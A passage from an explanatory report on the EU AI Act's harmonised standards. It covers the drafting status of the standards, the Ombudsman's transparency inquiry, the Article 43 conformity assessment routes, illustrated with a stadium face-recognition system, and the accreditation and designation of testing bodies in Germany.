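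| Subject | Position and plan in December 2025 | Status on 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | More than 400 reconsideration requests under review; draft due in mid-December | In development |
| Datasets, including bias | Working drafts expected around the turn of the year | In development |
| Logging | Joint draft with transparency and human oversight; enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 | In development |
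| Transparency | Same joint draft | In development |
| Human oversight | Same joint draft | In development |
| Accuracy | Joint draft with robustness; enquiry planned for 11 February 2026. Separate computer vision draft in consultation | In development |
| Robustness | Joint draft with accuracy | In development |
| Cybersecurity | Comprehensive rewrite after the Commission's review | In development |
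| Quality management | In public enquiry | Published in July 2026; reference in the Official Journal in October |
| Conformity assessment | New draft due in December; enquiry planned by February 2026 | In development |

"In development" can mean anything from an unfinished working draft to a text that has been through its enquiry, so the nine subjects may be at very different stages. The plans had also changed by July 2026, with logging, transparency and human oversight each getting a separate part of the trustworthiness standard instead of sharing one.

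EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to publication in the Official Journal, even though the working group had agreed on it unanimously. At the same pace, a draft that enters its enquiry in December 2026 would be published there around December 2027, just as the Annex III rules begin to apply. Skipping the Formal Vote could shorten the process, while another critical review by the Commission would lengthen it. Providers of Annex I products have eight more months, but for Annex III systems the postponement may already be too short to give companies the year of preparation that BDI says they need.

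### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders can't easily see where a draft is stuck or who is holding it up. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, an organisation that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the AI standards work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and make public the minutes and working documents of JTC 21 and its groups.

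The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting process has to be open too. The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that disclosing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

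The Commission also said it did not hold the information. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent. But seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and several have access to its folders. The Commission can therefore follow the work closely and still tell someone who asks for minutes that it does not receive them directly.

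On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. In the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is limited evidence against the charge that industry dominates. "Independents" may include consultants with industrial clients, which is why the complaint asked about clients, and a count of experts does not show who has the time to write the standards.

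In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to preparatory documents. She asked for a meeting on what legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision. The decision credits the Commission with concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, a meaningful review of the finished standards, and efforts to involve civil society. But it also encourages the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and makes several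 suggestions. Two days later Anjinho made the request public in European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own confidentiality rules. Unless those rules change, nobody outside the committee can look up whether a company such as TÜV AI.Lab has an expert in a working group.

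## What do the standards change for testing bodies?

Harmonised standards give testing bodies criteria to test against, but for some AI systems they let the provider do without an outside test. Article 43 of the AI Act determines which systems need an outside test. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote the article's rules for regulated products and left those for Annex III systems unchanged.

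### The routes in Article 43

Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own quality management system and technical documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It then monitors the quality management system and may test the AI system further. For products that other EU laws regulate, providers follow the procedure in those laws, with the AI requirements added.

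The table's entries for Annex III systems are based on the European Commission's *Article 43*, and those for products are based on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| System | Route | Effect of harmonised standards on the route |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1): remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | Internal control or notified body | Without them, a notified body is compulsory |
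| All other Annex III systems, for example software that selects job applicants | Internal control | None |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, for example medical devices, toys and lifts | Procedure in the product law | Can remove the notified body where the product law offers that option |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, for example cars, aircraft and now machinery | The sector's own rules | None under Article 43 |

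A system that falls under both Annex III and a Section A product law takes the product route.

The last row now includes machinery. Lawmakers settled the dispute over Annex I by moving only this sector to Section B. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own AI standards. JTC 21's work therefore still matters to companies that test machines.

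Providers have to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't require a new one.

### A biometric system as an example

Suppose a company sells face recognition to football stadiums, which use it to spot banned visitors where the law allows this. The system identifies people at a distance, so it comes under point 1 of Annex III. What the company must do depends on the standards for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which run from risk management to cybersecurity:

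- If the company has fully applied harmonised standards for these requirements, it may choose between internal control and a notified body.
- If the standards do not exist, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications instead, it needs a notified body.
- If it has applied the standards only in part, it also needs a notified body.
- If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, it needs a notified body for the restricted part.

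The wording is less clear when there are standards for logging and accuracy but none for cybersecurity. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, read the article strictly, so that the provider must go to a notified body unless standards or common specifications are available and it has applied them in full.

Under Article 43, the choice of internal control depends on standards for Section 2. EN 18286, the quality management standard, supports Article 17, which is outside that section, so following it alone does not give a provider that choice. The stadium company could follow EN 18286 in full and still need a notified body. The standard would help it through the audit of its quality management system, but the notified body would still have to examine the technical documentation of the face recognition system.

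If JTC 21 has not finished the other standards by 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III start to apply, providers of high-risk biometric systems will need a notified body. This would create compulsory work for testing bodies until the standards are finished. After that, a provider could still choose an outside test, for instance because a customer wants an independent certificate.

Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues give toys and certain watercraft as examples. If such a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may avoid the assessment only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the requirements in Section 2. A single missing standard, on cybersecurity for example, could therefore mean that a notified body must still assess the product. The X-ray software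 company does not have this option if medical device law requires a notified body for its product.

For the remaining Annex III systems, standards cannot change whether an outside test is required. In 2022, TÜV-Verband demanded that a notified body check every high-risk system, but this did not become law. The Commission may, however, extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to these Annex III systems. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a shortage of competent testers would count against an extension.

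### What testers lack without standards

Suppose 50,000 people attend a match, ten of them banned. The face recognition system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 50 other visitors. It judges about 99.9 per cent of the crowd correctly, yet 50 of its 59 alarms are false. To decide whether the system has the "appropriate level of accuracy" that the Act requires, a tester needs to know which measure to use and what value is good enough.

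The tester also needs reference data, meaning images for which the right answer is known. Software will score better at a laboratory that tests it on sharp portraits than at one that uses dim pictures from stadium cameras. The stadium company may choose any notified body, so without common metrics and data the same software could pass with one and fail with another.

At the July 2024 webinar where Hallensleben spoke, Kuch of DAkkS complained of these gaps and said part of the difficulty was timing. Experts were still writing the requirements for AI systems while testers were supposed to be preparing to check them. She also listed questions that testing bodies should help answer, including which existing assessment standards need additions for AI and how to tell whether an AI system is a safety component.

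The 2026 amendment partly clarifies which AI counts as a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A tester still has to judge what harm a failure could cause, which is easier for a lift's brakes than for software that advises its operator.

### Weaknesses in the procedures

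Even with better criteria, the assessment procedures would have gaps. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues, who all work for DAkkS but write in their own names, mapped the procedures available for each category of product in Section A. Many product laws allow procedures that do not include an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. In one common combination, an outside body examines a sample product and the manufacturer then checks its own production.

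A single inspection can work for a product that does not change afterwards. But an AI system may keep learning, or behave in ways that one inspection cannot predict. Jacobs and colleagues therefore consider two further checks essential: an assessment of how the provider's organisation handles changes and unforeseen events, and continuous surveillance of the system in use.

When they wrote, the Commission had proposed to require an audit of the quality management system for Section A products but to delete the rules on examining the technical documentation and testing the AI system. They warned that this would create the opposite weakness, since some products could pass based on how their maker is organised, without anyone testing the AI. The final amendment avoids this by adding the audit and later surveillance while keeping the checks of the AI system.

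Internal control under Annex VI remains weaker than assessment under Annex VII, which includes surveillance by a notified body. A provider of software that selects job applicants assesses its own quality management system once. It must monitor the software after sale, but no notified body checks whether it does so properly.

The requirements also do not apply to some risky products at all. The law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, so AI in them does not count as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues cite custom-made software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, where an error could kill a patient. They call for an urgent correction, but the amendment contains no rule for such cases. Technical standards cannot solve this problem, because the provider has no duty under the Act that a standard could support.

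### Standards for the testers themselves

Notified bodies usually prove their competence through accreditation, in which a national body such as DAkkS checks them against international standards. Three of these matter most here:

| Standard | Type of body | Use under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Preferred for Annex VII and for most product procedures |
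| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditors and certifiers of management systems | Preferred for some product procedures based on quality assurance, with extra proof of product knowledge |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Possible role in measuring a system's performance |

The preferences are not legally binding. They come from European co-operation for Accreditation, which aims to align practice across the EU. It chose ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII because the Annex VII procedure covers technical documentation as well as a management system. An auditor with only an ISO/IEC 17021-1 accreditation could judge whether the stadium company has a sound process for handling false alarms, but not whether its face recognition works. Jacobs and colleagues find the competence requirements well suited to AI overall, even where they criticise the procedures.

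Accreditation is not compulsory. A body may submit other evidence of its competence, but the Commission and the other member states then have two months to object to its notification instead of two weeks.

None of the three standards is specific to AI. JTC 21 is drafting a conformity assessment standard, prEN 18285, that is meant to describe how to assess an AI system. Its contents were still unclear in July 2024, according to slides the chair of the German committee showed at the webinar. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (February 2026) gives a fuller account. The planned standard covers the phases and checkpoints of an assessment, the types of evidence needed for each requirement, and the roles of the provider and assessor. It also includes report templates and guidance on audit depth and sampling. VDE sells advice on the subject, and the draft may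 have changed since then.

If prEN 18285 turns out as VDE describes, two notified bodies examining the stadium system would ask for similar evidence and report it in the same form. They would still need the standards on accuracy and data to judge whether 50 false alarms are too many.

### Designation in Germany

Member states had to name at least one notifying authority, the public body that designates notified bodies, by 2 August 2025, as the German government's bill in the Bundestag acknowledged. The law that assigns this task in Germany came into force almost a year after that date, on 29 July 2026. Under the text in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), responsibility depends on the type of system:

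- For AI in Section A products, the authorities that already designate testing bodies under each product law generally do so under the AI Act too.
- For biometric systems, the Federal Office for Information Security is the notifying authority for the time being, and DAkkS assesses and monitors the testing bodies.

The law creates a procedure for designating testing companies. A company has to apply and specify the types of AI it wants to assess, using a list of codes that the Digital Omnibus added to the Act. To test the stadium system, it would need the code for remote biometric identification and would probably add the one for AI that processes images and video. If the company meets the requirements, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, and the company may start work if none of them objects.

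Bodies that already test products have more time to seek designation under the AI Act. They may at first assess high-risk AI in those products without a separate designation, provided the authorities have checked their independence and AI competence as part of their existing notification. They must apply for a designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for Annex I apply. Where the product law provides for it, a single application covers both laws, which partly meets BDI's wish for a check of only what is new. For biometrics, however, a testing body needs its designation before it can assess anything under the Act.

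With so many authorities involved, one could interpret the requirements more strictly than another. The Bundesnetzagentur runs a new coordination centre that is meant to support the authorities in complex decisions and coordinate their work (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

Private testers do not act as notified bodies for biometric systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities. The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, does so instead. For German federal authorities, this is generally an independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, while the states name their own authorities.

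### Knowing what to test and earning from it

Testing bodies know which requirements a tester can verify, and they earn money when verification is required. The Act encourages them to join the standards work by requiring notified bodies to take part in the European standards organisations, directly or through representatives, or else keep up to date with the relevant standards.

In a drafting group, a testing company could push for elaborate tests that only specialists can run. It would also have little financial reason to speed up a standard that frees biometric providers from compulsory testing. The same concern applies to TÜV AI.Lab, whose owners could one day charge for tests based on the criteria it develops. However, testers are a small part of JTC 21 and cannot make outside testing a legal requirement by voting for it. At the July 2024 webinar, speakers worried that testing companies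 were contributing too little.

Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. The stadium company can choose its notified body, so a strict body risks losing customers to a more lenient one. The AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, but the Commission has to delegate this work to notified bodies, and the provider still pays them directly.

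The Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body may not help to design, develop or market high-risk AI, or offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It remains responsible for its subcontractors, who must meet the same requirements. If a body fails to meet the requirements, the notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation and require it to withdraw certificates it should not have issued. The Commission can intervene if a member state fails to act.

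These rules deal well with close ties to a single provider. They do less about a testing company's general need to keep its customers satisfied, which remains even if it never advises anyone. Detailed standards would help here too. If a standard specifies the metric, the test data and the evidence required, an authority reviewing the stadium system's certificate can show that a notified body was too lenient. Without such a standard, the body can defend almost any result as its professional judgement.
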